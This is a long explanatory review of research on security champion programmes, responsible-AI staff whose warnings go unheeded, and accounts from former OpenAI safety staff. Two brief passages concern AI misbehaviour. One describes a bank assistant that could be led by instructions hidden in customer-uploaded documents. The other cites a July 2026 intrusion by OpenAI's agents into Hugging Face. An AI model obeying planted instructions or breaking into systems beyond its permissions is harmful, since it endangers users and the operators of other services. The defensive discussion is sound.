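Lopez, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Security Responses in Software Development*, looked for security in the ordinary work of two British companies, both bought by larger firms in 2016. One made software for managing employees' work, and the other built software for clients of a management consultancy. The researchers collected data from 23 developers over 2.5 years, as visitors rather than employees. At the first company, they watched three teams for one sprint and interviewed 13 developers. At the second, they observed for only a day and a half, held interviews, and ran sessions in which engineers built physical models of their projects.

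This approach gave the researchers less chance to influence the teams, but it also limited what they could see. At the first company, they revealed their interest in security only gradually, so that developers would not put on a show of it. They watched two developers spend about three hours adding records that a European privacy law required. Neither developer mentioned privacy or security. They did the work because it was their task for the day, which suggests that a team can do protective work without talking much about privacy or security.

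The same company had made some of its security work routine. Each week it ran automated tests for common weaknesses in web software. A product owner, who managed the developers' list of work, turned the results into tasks. The team dealt with serious ones at once and queued the rest. The office also had a string of flags marking important milestones, and one read "bcrypt", a method for protecting stored passwords. In a small way, the flag gave invisible work the kind of recognition a new feature gets.

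The other company had more trouble. Its software teams tried adding security audits to their code integration process, but gave up because the audits slowed them down. The new parent company had its own security team, which worked in parallel with the engineers. A specification might require high security, but months could pass before anyone discussed what that meant. In one case, developers found out late in a project that their work had failed a security audit.

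Lopez and colleagues could not return to either company in the longer term, so the weekly tests may not have lasted. They relied largely on what developers told them and did not check the code for effects.

### What happens when the keen person moves on?

Finding developers who care about a practice might help it last. Lopez and colleagues met several, and their stories show how much such interest depends on circumstances. One developer had learned about web vulnerabilities at a previous company, where his team had to run a scanning tool and he took an interest because it was "in front of me". At his current company, a promotion had left him with less time. He said, "I am not looking for these holes", though he would fix a flaw if someone found it.

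Another had led a project for a financial client who let him design the security from the beginning. He learned a lot about cryptography and was still interested in it, but clients on later projects gave him less say, and he was thinking of moving on to other technologies. Neither man had forgotten what he knew. Lopez and colleagues conclude that a company's priorities may do more for security than enthusiastic individuals do, because developers felt able to act when the company or client cared about security, whatever their own skill or conviction.

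Assal and colleagues put more weight on the individual. They use self-determination theory, a psychological theory that ranks motives by how much they come from within the person. At one end, a developer has no motivation because she can't do the work, doesn't think it's hers, or objects to it. The next developer acts only because of outside pressure, such as the fear of losing business, and the one after that acts out of pride or guilt. Further along, one developer considers security important, and another has made protecting users her own goal. At the far end, a developer does the work because she enjoys it.

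The theory predicts better results from motives nearer that end. Assal and colleagues believe their interviews fit this prediction, but they relied on their interpretation of what developers said about their teams and did not measure the security of the code. The password experiments are a useful check because a one-sentence request from a client got many indifferent developers to do much better work.

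The two views are compatible if each applies to a different part of the job. A company can schedule a named task and check whether it's done, and then the developer's motive may not matter much. But some flaws are found through curiosity, which a company can't schedule. At the workforce software company, a tester wondered what would happen if she tried something odd, and she found a way to get at clients' data. Her team then dropped its normal process and fixed the flaw quickly, which it could do because the company let people interrupt their plans.

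Ashenden and Ollis (2020) similarly argue in *Putting Security in Software Development* that companies should look at the practices of whole groups as well as train individuals. A trained developer who returns to a team with no time for security faces the same problem as the people who attended the three-day workshop.

### Would the same approach work in machine learning research?

None of these studies examined a machine learning team, but the findings probably carry over to those that build products. A team that builds a customer assistant, for example, also has releases, a list of planned features and managers who rank them. If it pays for red teaming and turns each successful attack into a ticket, it may well fix those attacks but build the next assistant the same way.

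Research groups differ more, because they write much of their code to answer one question and may throw it away within a fortnight. Researchers are often right not to repair every flaw in such code. But an experiment can leave behind things that last much longer, such as a dataset, model weights, a password or an account with broad permissions. The private key that Tuladhar and colleagues describe ended up on a public server because of an installation method that the company had stopped using for customers years before. A research group could easily leave something similar behind, and nobody would be responsible for it once the experiment had ended.

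Research teams could therefore attach security habits to the parts of their work that persist. They could check a dataset when someone first stores it for others to use, check permissions when someone opens or closes a project, and review changes to shared training code as they would changes to a product. Researchers could then plan security work around these events, as software teams plan it around a list of features, although no study has tested whether they would keep up the checks.

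Unclear requirements are a harder problem, because a researcher who doesn't yet know what her model will be able to do can't look up the right precaution. A checklist that tells her to think about new risks would probably achieve as little as the one the dashboard team adopted. An expert who works with the group could help more by discussing a particular experiment before it starts. But even after a year and a half with a stable product, Tuladhar and colleagues' security engineer still lacked details he needed, and research projects may change faster than an expert can learn them.

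Research groups may also have an advantage because their members are used to questioning each other's methods. They could briefly discuss how someone might attack or misuse an experiment in the same meeting where they discuss its design. The scoring method might suit them too, since it brings out disagreements that a form would hide. As in the software teams, though, the discussion will probably change little unless someone leaves the meeting with a task and the time to do it.

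## Do security champion programmes work?

One of the five engineers on the team that Tuladhar and colleagues observed already had a strong background in security. Most teams have no such engineer, and few companies can afford to put a specialist in every team. Many instead train security champions, developers who spend part of their time promoting and doing security work in their own team and who can ask the company's specialists for help.

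Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), an industry survey, covered 130 companies with about 270,000 developers and 3,600 central software security staff, or one specialist for every 75 developers. The companies also had 7,500 champions, or one for every 36 developers. Champion programmes clearly get more people working on security. It is much less clear that they reduce software flaws, because hardly anyone has measured this.

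### How a programme runs

The central security team first has to find its champions. According to Black Duck, some companies choose one or two people in each product group, while others want someone for each technology or region. Companies may ask for volunteers or have managers pick people.

*Enabling Security Champions* (Opdenbusch, 2025) lists threat modelling, penetration testing and the safe handling of passwords and keys among the usual training topics for champions. Sage, a British maker of business software, has more than 200 champions who spend 3.5 hours a week, a tenth of their time, improving their skills. That figure comes from *One Culture of Security* (2023) by Secure Code Warrior, the company that supplied the training.

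Champions then take on security tasks in their teams. At the cloud company AWS, every product needs an independent security review before launch. AWS started its champion programme because its security staff could become a bottleneck at this stage. Its champions, called Guardians, prepare their team's first submission for the review, which should deal with the simpler problems before a specialist spends time on the product.

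The Norwegian firm Bouvet keeps its champions in touch through a chat channel and a monthly online meeting with news, a talk and a quiz for a symbolic prize. AWS's *Build a Security Champions Program* recommends question-and-answer sessions with the security team, awards, and contests between teams.

One suggested contest rewards the team that fixes the most security flaws, so a team that introduced 50 flaws and fixed 40 would beat a team that introduced five and fixed them all. Another rewards the team in whose code the security staff find the fewest defects. This avoids that problem but gives teams a reason to want less thorough reviews.

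### Where the 25% figure comes from

The most repeated evidence for champions is that companies with a programme score 25% higher on the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). Synopsys, which used to publish the BSIMM survey, wrote on its website that running a programme has a "measurable impact" on scores. That claim comes almost word for word from the summary of the 2023 *BSIMM14 Report*.

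A BSIMM score is the number of security activities, out of 126, that a company does widely and thoroughly enough to get credit for. Assessors interview the company's staff about activities such as using automated code review tools or hiring outside penetration testers. Doing more of these activities may well make a company's software safer, but the scores don't show whether it does, because assessors don't count software flaws or successful attacks.

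Having champions also raises the score directly, because three of the 126 activities are setting up or expanding a group of champions, giving the group extra training and events, and spotting new members by observation. In the next edition of Black Duck's *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, 67 of 121 companies got credit for the first activity, 41 for the second and nine for the third. If the 67 include all the companies credited for the other two, companies with champions averaged about 1.7 of these activities.

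This double counting explains only a small part of the gap. If companies without champions averaged 40 activities, those with champions would average 50, and fewer than two of the ten extra activities would be about champions.

The age of the security programme could explain much more. Older programmes have higher scores and are also more likely to have champions. BSIMM14 includes 18 companies that assessors had measured at least three times. Over about four and a half years, the number of these companies with credit for a champions group rose from five to 13, and the average score across all 18 rose by 21.9 activities, or roughly five a year. At that rate, we would expect a ten-activity gap if the companies with champions had simply started their security programmes two years earlier.

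Black Duck acknowledges in an appendix, under a chart of champions and scores, that "we don't have enough data to say which is the cause". The summary that people quote omits this caveat. The appendix also gives two different figures, 20% and 38%, for the share of the lowest-scoring companies that have champions, so even the correlation is less precise than it looks.

Academic work on the same records can't fill the gap because, although the samples are large, they cover only activities. *Infiltrating Security into Development*, by Weir, Migues and colleagues, analysed which activities companies adopt, and *Exploring the Shift* extended this kind of analysis to 211 organizations over 12 years.

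### When the keenest teams volunteer

According to AWS News' *How AWS built the Security Guardians program, a mechanism to distribute security ownership* (2023), the programme's results include 22.5% fewer findings of medium or high severity. Figures like this are open to selection bias, because the teams that get a champion may already differ from those that don't.

Suppose a company invites its teams to nominate security champions, and only the teams that already care about security volunteer. Those teams have an average of 20 open flaws each, while the others have 40. A year later, the company could truthfully announce that teams with champions have half as many flaws as other teams, even if the champions did nothing. The table shows this case and two others.

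| What happened during the year | Teams with champions | Other teams | Gap at the end | Extra improvement with champions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 20 → 20 | 40 → 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Every team improved equally | 20 → 15 | 40 → 35 | 20 | 0 |
| Teams with champions improved more | 20 → 10 | 40 → 35 | 25 | 5 |

A company needs the starting figures to see that champions made no difference in two of the three cases. If it looked only at the final gaps of 20, 20 and 25, it might conclude that champions worked well in all three.

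Even with starting figures, comparing volunteer teams with other teams can mislead, because a team that volunteers may have been about to tackle its flaws anyway and might have improved faster even without a champion. If a company has more volunteers than training places, it can draw lots and let the losing teams start six months later. It can then compare the two groups during those six months, since both volunteered and chance decided which got champions first.

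Flaw counts can make a programme look worse when it is working, because a good champion finds flaws that nobody knew about. A team's count could rise from 20 to 32 in the first months for this reason. The AWS figure might instead overstate the programme's benefit. A Guardian who prepares the submission may remove real flaws before the specialists review it, as the programme intends, but may also learn to describe a product so that it raises fewer questions.

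### What studies of champions have found

Researchers have mostly asked champions about their experiences. Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects*, surveyed 73 champions and held 11 interviews at Visma, a large Norwegian software company. Champions who had volunteered had different motives from those assigned by managers, and understood the job differently. Both the company and its champions had trouble with onboarding, communication and training. These findings are useful to anyone running a programme, but a survey of champions can't show whether their teams wrote safer code.

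*Security Champions Without Support* (Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring an effect. The researchers followed a large e-commerce company as it appointed champions in five development teams, and used OWASP SAMM, a standard assessment, to see which security practices each team adopted. They also interviewed 15 champions and developers. Adoption varied widely between the teams. The champions differed in knowledge and commitment, but agreed that the company's security experts and managers gave them too little support.

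All five teams got a champion, so keen teams could not select themselves into the programme. But the study had no comparison group without champions, and its assessment, like BSIMM, measured practices rather than flaws. The study shows fairly convincingly that appointing a champion isn't enough, but it can't show how much a well-supported one would achieve.

In 2025 Opdenbusch presented slides on a more recent, then unpublished, case study of a company whose champions met every two weeks. The researchers sat in on the meetings and found that the speakers did most of the talking and champions asked few questions. After collecting feedback, they helped the champions write a mission statement and ran a five-day workshop on secure coding. The biggest change was to split the champions into small groups, each with its own project, and have everyone meet only every four weeks to report progress.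 The slides contain no results on security, though the changes seem sensible.

Poor training can do harm, especially when it is given to champions, who are supposed to pass on what they learn to the whole team. *Caring Not Scaring* (Menges, Hielscher and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a workshop that prepared apprentices to be champions, using interviews, surveys and observation before, during and after it. The workshop influenced how the apprentices behaved, but the outside experts who taught it gave some outdated or incorrect information and recommended behaviour that broke the company's security policies.

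Privacy champions face similar conditions. In 2020 Tahaei and colleagues interviewed 12 of them in North America, Europe and Asia, according to *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022). The champions often faced competing priorities, a shortage of tools and a culture that didn't value privacy, according to a summary of the findings in *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law* (2026). They kept privacy on the agenda mainly by having informal conversations and getting managers to speak up for it.

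*Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers* (2022) suggests that managers reward privacy champions with money, public credit or even a T-shirt. It also recommends formal privacy procedures that champions can cite in an argument. The procedures probably matter more, because without them a champion has to win the same argument again in every project. Tahaei and colleagues interviewed only the champions, whose coworkers might have given a different account of who was causing delays.

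### Should a champion be the person who follows every rule?

Companies often look for champions who know the security policy and set an example by following it. In *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture*, Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017) argue that this approach misses many of the people who could help most.

The study used survey responses from 608 employees of a large company. The survey described awkward situations based on earlier interviews there, such as having to send data to a client when the secure method didn't work, and asked people to choose from several responses. The answers placed each person on a scale of attitudes to security and in one of four groups. Hierarchists rely on existing rules and systems, individualists on themselves, and egalitarians on the people around them, while fatalists feel that what they do makes little difference.

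The mix varied a lot between divisions. Hierarchists dominated in sales and services, where predictable procedures suit work with customers. In operations, 55% of the people with the strongest attitudes to security were fatalists. They knew about security but apparently saw it as somebody else's job or had given up on it. One operations employee explained that teams shared logins "precisely because individual logins might not be working". A champion there would probably achieve nothing by reminding staff about the password policy, but might become very popular by getting the logins fixed.

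About 43% of individualists added optional comments to their answers, compared with 25% of hierarchists. Hierarchists, who most resemble the usual idea of a champion, were therefore the least likely to volunteer an opinion about a rule or suggest an alternative. A company that appoints only them may get champions who pass on its policies but rarely report that one is unworkable. The research on shadow security found that security staff need that information because employees usually hide their workarounds.

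Becker and colleagues didn't study actual champions or test whether an individualist does the job better. Most of the employees surveyed weren't developers, the survey sorted people into groups using three or four questions, and one of the four divisions had only 33 respondents. The results are a good reason to choose different champions for different teams, but a poor basis for screening candidates by personality.

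### How programmes fail

*Security Champions*, a case study from OWASP, gives an unusually frank account of a programme that went wrong and recovered. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The author set up the programme at a company with more than 15 development teams and ran it for four years.

At first, each team leader named one person as a champion. The champions had to attend a two-hour weekly meeting, with a lecture and homework. Within a few weeks many had stopped coming. Some had never been very interested in security, and they found the amount of material overwhelming.

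Developers call people whom managers appoint in this way "voluntold". Asthana, Ifland and colleagues, who worked at companies including Siemens, Boeing and Dell, use the word for senior developers who get security work because of an audit or a client's demand. They warn that informal arrangements like this, without management support or clear incentives, usually struggle or fail. They base this warning on experience rather than a study, but the OWASP case fits it.

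The author then limited the programme to volunteers, replaced the lectures with workshops and halved the number of meetings. About half the original champions came back and took more interest. But some teams now had no champion, and they may have been the ones that most needed one.

Even a willing champion with 3.5 hours a week for the role would have spent more than half of that time at the original weekly meetings, before doing the homework or helping anyone. If teammates asked for four one-hour reviews a week, the champion would fall further behind every week even without attending any meetings. A manager who grants those hours also has to remove some of the champion's other work.

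Giving champions **authority** eventually drew in the remaining teams. Projects at the company needed the central security team's approval at several points, which sometimes delayed them. The company let champions give some of these approvals, and most teams soon wanted a champion. By the end there were more champions than teams. After this change, the author also asked champions to give each other 15-minute talks on particular vulnerabilities, and some repeated the talks to their own teams.

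Delegating approvals gave champions a real decision to make and their teams a selfish reason to support them. But the teams wanted faster approvals, not necessarily better security. A champion who refuses approval has to face colleagues who miss a deadline as a result, and may depend on the team's manager for a promotion. Critics saw the same weakness in Meta's plan to let product teams confirm their own compliance. The author believes the champion programme improved security, but gives no count of flaws from before or after.

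A company can limit the risk by delegating only routine decisions and checking a sample of them. AWS's *SEC11-BP08 Build a program that embeds security ownership in workload teams* recommends that development teams make security decisions but that the security team validate them in a review.

That advice also guards against treating champions as a cheap replacement for specialists. Forty champions with 3.5 hours each provide 140 hours a week, as many as four full-time employees, but they spend much of that time learning. None of them may ever have investigated a break-in, and none has a whole day for a difficult problem. If the company cuts two specialists because it has champions, the champions lose the people who train them and answer their questions. The champions Gutfleisch and colleagues interviewed were already short of that help.

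Programmes gradually lose the champions they train through **turnover**. Among the BSIMM14 companies with a programme, the median number of champions was 40. If a quarter of champions left the role each year, a company with 40 would have to recruit and train ten people a year to keep that number, and little more than half of the original group would remain after two years. Promotion can also remove champions. Lopez and colleagues met a developer who no longer had time to look for holes after being promoted. A deputy who already attends the meetings would make the handover easier.

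### Champions for machine learning and responsible AI

These studies cover ordinary software and office work, and none evaluated champions in machine learning teams. Some companies have similar champions, such as Microsoft, whose responsible AI champions in engineering and sales teams explain the company's principles to colleagues and help them recognise cases that need a specialist. The design resembles a security champion network, so it probably has the same weaknesses, but a description of the role doesn't show how well people carry it out.

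Machine learning teams could benefit more than most teams from a named security champion, because defending the model is often nobody's main job. A champion could at least find out what the people who collect data, train models and run them each know.

Security champions help specialists reach more teams, but almost none of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had a specialist in attacks on models to turn to. A company without one would have nobody to train its champions or answer their hard questions, so it would do better to hire a specialist before appointing champions.

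At the bank whose assistant answers customers' questions about their accounts, the champion needs to know where the team's data came from, who can put text in front of the model, and what the model can do with its access to accounts. She doesn't need to be able to invent a new attack. If the team wants the assistant to read documents that customers upload, most of them will see this as a convenience, but the champion should recognise that an attacker could hide instructions in a document. She could ask that the assistant be unable to move money while it handles uploaded files, and have a specialist test the feature before launch.

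A responsible AI champion on the same team would look for different problems, such as the assistant giving worse answers to customers who write in imperfect English. Someone who is good at one job may know little about the other, and half a day a week is hardly enough for either. Training one person to recognise both kinds of problem and pass them to the right specialist is probably more realistic than expecting her to solve them.

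She also needs permission to do certain things:

- see the data records and logs of neighbouring teams, so that she can trace poisoned data
- put a security or safety task into the team's plan, with time to do it
- approve routine changes, such as a new experiment within a lab's standard computing environment
- send anything beyond that to a specialist, without first having to persuade her manager

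A security champion should not approve her own team's launch, for the same reasons that delegated approvals are risky in ordinary software. The stakes may be higher in machine learning, and reviewers can less often decide whether a launch is safe by checking it against a known standard.

Research groups may do better to appoint champions for things that outlast a single project, such as a shared training codebase or a collection of datasets, than for each project. The champions' training would also need frequent updates. The apprentices whom Menges and colleagues observed were taught outdated advice about ordinary office security, and methods of attacking language models change much faster than office security does.

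## Why do staff who raise risks often fail to change the outcome?

A security champion or a responsible AI specialist may spot a real problem, explain it well and still see the product launch unchanged. Suppose a specialist at the bank finds that the new assistant gives worse answers to customers who write in imperfect English. She needs an engineer for two weeks and a product manager willing to delay the launch, but neither works for her. Research on responsible AI describes many people in her position, and former employees of frontier labs have publicly described similar experiences.

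### More awareness, but still a low priority

The broadest evidence comes from a review by Deng and colleagues. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in several fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies involving people who work on AI in companies. Most of this research is recent, with two papers from 2019 and 49 from 2024. All nine reviewers had written papers that met the review's criteria, so they were partly judging their own field's work.

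The review found progress. In early studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness, and some discovered biases "by happenstance". From 2023 on, many described regular testing procedures, and companies had created jobs for this work. Some employees' performance targets included good documentation. Vaast, whose work the review covers, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, which avoids comparing two different samples. These practitioners thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously, although this is their impression and not a record of what companies did.

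More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Managers assigned engineers to the main model first, and product teams set deadlines that left time only for a superficial check. Leaders often resisted responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners burned out, and others chose projects with better resources. Start-ups had even more trouble finding time and money for the work.

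Three quarters of the papers mention an obstacle, but the share of companies that have it could differ, because researchers often interview people who do responsible AI work, and those people have good reason to notice when they lack time or staff. Only two of the studies are controlled experiments, so the studies are much better evidence of what the obstacles are than of which remedy would remove them.

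### Persuading one team at a time

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. It calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for a new practice without much formal authority. Their companies had published principles, but these had little connection to product teams' daily work.

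The ethics staff had three main difficulties. Product teams worked towards launches, so a request for more testing looked like a delay. Companies also rewarded results they could measure, and a prevented harm is hard to measure. Finally, frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that the ethics staff relied on. The bank's specialist might spend three months gaining a product manager's trust before the bank moved that manager to another product. She would then have to start again with someone who had never heard of the problem.

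This way of working also puts the risk on the person who raises the concern. A specialist who asks for a test the company requires is doing her job, but if the test is optional, her colleagues see her as the person who keeps causing delays, and her next performance review may depend on the people she annoyed. Ali and colleagues found that the personal risk was greatest for workers from marginalized backgrounds.

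Engineers have similar problems, even though companies need them and pay them well. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21, letting them define their own concerns. These ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. What the workers could do depended partly on the company's incentives and partly on their own circumstances, such as whether they relied on the job for income or a work visa. Widder and colleagues concluded that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, and that training people to spot ethical problems would not be enough.

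An engineer can fix a bug on her own, but she can stop a sale to a military customer only by persuading people several levels above her. Widder and colleagues suggest that employees would do better by acting together. A company can ignore or replace one worried engineer more easily than forty. Acting together would help most where many colleagues share a concern, and less where only one specialist understands the problem.

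Neither study checked whether the people who raised concerns were right, and a company that gave in to every objection would make bad decisions. A fairer test of a company is whether someone with the authority to act considers the concern, makes a decision and explains it. By the interviewees' accounts, many companies would fail this test, because the concern never reached such a person or got no answer.

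### What a checklist can and cannot do

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues asked 26 practitioners at 19 organizations what helped or hindered their work on responsible AI. Companies tended to react to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, instead of looking for harm in advance. Often nobody was clearly accountable for the results of the work, and people got no credit for it under the usual performance measures. The practitioners hoped for companies that would assess risks throughout development, reward people for doing so and give them a say in decisions.

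These wishes fit what Ali and colleagues found two years later. But Rakova and colleagues did not follow a company as it made the changes, so their study can't show which matters most or whether one would work without the others.

A checklist is one of the easier ways to make a concern less personal. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* describes how Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The practitioners said that fairness work usually depended on individual advocates, who could face social consequences for slowing their team down. A checklist could turn an advocate's request into a normal step. The specialist at the bank could then say that item six requires a test with different kinds of English, without having to argue that the subject matters.

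The practitioners also knew that a busy team could tick item six without running a serious test. They wanted a checklist that fitted into the team's existing work and came with the resources and leadership support to carry it out. The lesson, according to *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), is that checklists should be treated as part of an organization's infrastructure and cannot work by themselves.

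Teams seem to use fairness checklists more than they used to. Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 study, also led by Madaio, in which data scientists and product managers rewrote checklist items to suit their own tools and routines. Earlier researchers had rarely seen such checklists in daily use. It is less clear whether the products became fairer, because the researchers asked about the practitioners' work and did not compare similar products built with and without a checklist.

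### How concerns get lost among people who care

Commercial pressure could explain much of this. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems against human trafficking to see what happens when people share a strong social purpose. The interviewees came from law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support groups. Nearly everyone in this field wants to reduce exploitation, but concerns about the systems still went unaddressed.

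Do-Ngoc and Carmel divide the process into four steps. Someone has to notice an issue, judge it important, and find a way to act on it, and then the team has to build the answer into the system or its rules. A concern can fail at any step. As an invented example, if four out of five concerns survived each step, only about two in five would change anything (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). In practice the steps overlap and people go back and forth between them, but a company could still lose most concerns this way even if nobody was especially hostile to them.

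A team that searches online advertisements for signs of trafficking has to decide which features count as signs. Some features of escort advertisements that researchers have used also appear in advertisements by consenting sex workers. An engineer may see this overlap as an accuracy problem and look for better data, while someone who supports survivors may worry that the police will question or arrest the wrong people. If the team records the overlap only as an accuracy problem, it may improve the model and never discuss what the police should be allowed to do with the results.

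This kind of misunderstanding can happen in an ordinary company too. When the bank's specialist reports that the assistant treats some customers unfairly, the engineers may think she means that average accuracy is slightly low, check that it meets the target and close the ticket. She would do better to ask for a separate target for customers who write in imperfect English. The anti-trafficking study shows that better motives would not solve the whole problem, but it is small and covers an unusual field, so it can't show how often misunderstandings cause concerns to be dropped.

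### Does it help to argue from profit?

Staff who lack authority often try to persuade leaders that responsible AI is good for business. According to Deng and colleagues, this is one of the main arguments many practitioners use. These practitioners say the work will keep customers' trust, protect the company's reputation and reduce legal risk. Some management scholars go further and want companies to make these benefits central to their strategy.

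The argument can succeed, especially when a particular customer wants the work done. In two of the studies reviewed, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers had visibly asked for it. A customer's request is more persuasive than a general promise of long-term trust because a manager can see which sale depends on the work.

But many practitioners told researchers that arguing from profit was more likely to produce surface compliance than real change. Some companies had adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, and others acted ethically only where it suited the business. This might happen because a superficial response can be more profitable than a proper repair. Suppose a biased model is likely to cost a company $400,000 in lost customers and bad publicity. A proper repair costs $300,000 and prevents the whole loss, so the company gains $100,000. A public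 statement and a limited test cost $50,000 and prevent $250,000 of the loss, mostly by reassuring people, so the company gains $200,000. A manager persuaded by the profit argument should choose the statement and test, even though the model will keep harming the same people.

The argument from profit also fails for harms that never affect the company's profits, such as mistreatment that customers can't detect. A specialist who has always relied on it then has no argument left. It seems sensible to use the argument to get a specific commitment, such as a test with a pass mark, because a company can't fulfill that by issuing a statement. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing requests that make different arguments.

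**Regulation** often helps staff persuade leaders, and even a law that isn't yet in force can lead a company to hire people and write policies. Pointing to the law works best where a legal department already has the leaders' attention. But the company may do only what a regulator can see. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's research on US anti-discrimination law, which found that companies set up personnel procedures and courts accepted these as signs of good faith, even when little else had changed. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators should ask companies how they dealt with the risks they found, instead of mainly asking for more documents.

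The specialist's warning might not be recorded and then ignored if the bank had to explain to a regulator why it launched with a known problem. The product manager would then want a better reason for launching than the deadline.

### Testimony from inside OpenAI

The studies above provide little evidence about frontier labs, where researchers have had hardly any access. Most of what outsiders know about how these companies treat internal concerns comes from people who have left. Their accounts are good evidence of what some well-placed insiders believe, but they don't show how often labs ignore warnings, because satisfied people rarely write publicly about their experience and current employees may not be free to talk.

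On October 3, 2026, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI. In three and a half years there, he had helped draft its policy on severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Despite this work, he thought OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care" required.

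Robinson mainly objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its protections. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this method "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. As evidence, he cited the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

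Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" to prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. In a longer account of his essay, *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Robinson said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He recommended that labs learn from those industries and, before building much more capable models, develop the science to make sure models behave safely when nobody is watching. He thought the pressure to do this would have to come from outside, because staff who were always rushing had little chance to consider major changes.

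Trial and error can be a reasonable way to improve a product, because a company that releases early may learn things that no test before release would have shown. It works well as long as the company can recover from each failure. Robinson's disagreement with OpenAI is largely about whether failures are still recoverable.

The comparison with nuclear power also has limits. Engineers understand fairly well how a reactor can fail, so they can add a second protection that works when the first doesn't. AI researchers understand their models less well, so two protections may fail for the same unexpected reason. This weakens the idea that a lab could simply copy another industry's methods, and strengthens Robinson's case for doing more science first.

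OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model that had failed the company's own safety tests. That supports its reply in at least one case and shows that safety work can change an outcome there. But a failed test may be harder to dismiss than a colleague's worry, and much of Robinson's criticism concerned risks that nobody has a good test for.

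Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. This fits the research on ordinary companies, where people mostly blame ignored concerns on the schedule and a lack of authority rather than bad intentions.

Other safety staff had made similar complaints before him. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), resigned in May 2024 and said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Three months later Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that people who focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized".

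A Gizmodo timeline shows repeated departures and reorganizations in OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team when he left. The leader of its work on readiness for advanced AI left that October, and the head of its safety research on mental health left a year later. In February 2026 the company disbanded another team, which seems to have taken over part of Leike's old work. Ali and colleagues' findings suggest why this turnover might matter even if each change had a good reason. People who have to persuade others need to know whom to talk to, and every departure or reorganization removes some of those contacts, though nobody has measured this effect at OpenAI.

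These accounts come from a few former employees, but a petition gives a slightly wider view. In October 2026, three former OpenAI researchers wrote that 394 of the company's employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about controlling the pace of AI development. By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed a call by the head of Anthropic, a rival lab, for the industry to slow down. Employees may have had some influence on their company's public position, but Altman could have had other reasons, and backing a slowdown is much easier than delaying a particular model.

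### The three dismissals

OpenAI had by then just fired Wang and her two co-authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that the company dismissed the three safety researchers over claims that they shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes a spokesperson as saying an investigation confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

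The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, denied this a week later in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time, and that the company had encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organizations. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work as they had before. OpenAI answered the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

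Korbak and Balesni had also worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, where Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes this work as one reason the case attracted so much attention. Their involvement doesn't show that the investigation had anything to do with the dismissals.

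Outsiders can't tell from these statements what the researchers shared or what the rules allowed, and each side has an interest in defending its own version. Both accounts could be partly true, because people may break a written rule while doing what everyone around them does, especially if managers have long tolerated it.

Details of an unreleased model or its protections could help an attacker, so a lab has good reason to prevent careless sharing, even with friendly organizations. But outside experts can't check a lab's safety work without seeing some of those details. If staff don't know what they may share, the cautious ones will share nothing, and others will go by usual practice and perhaps lose their jobs. A written procedure that names the approved organizations, the kinds of information and the person who can approve sharing would limit the security risk while letting outside experts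 check the work.

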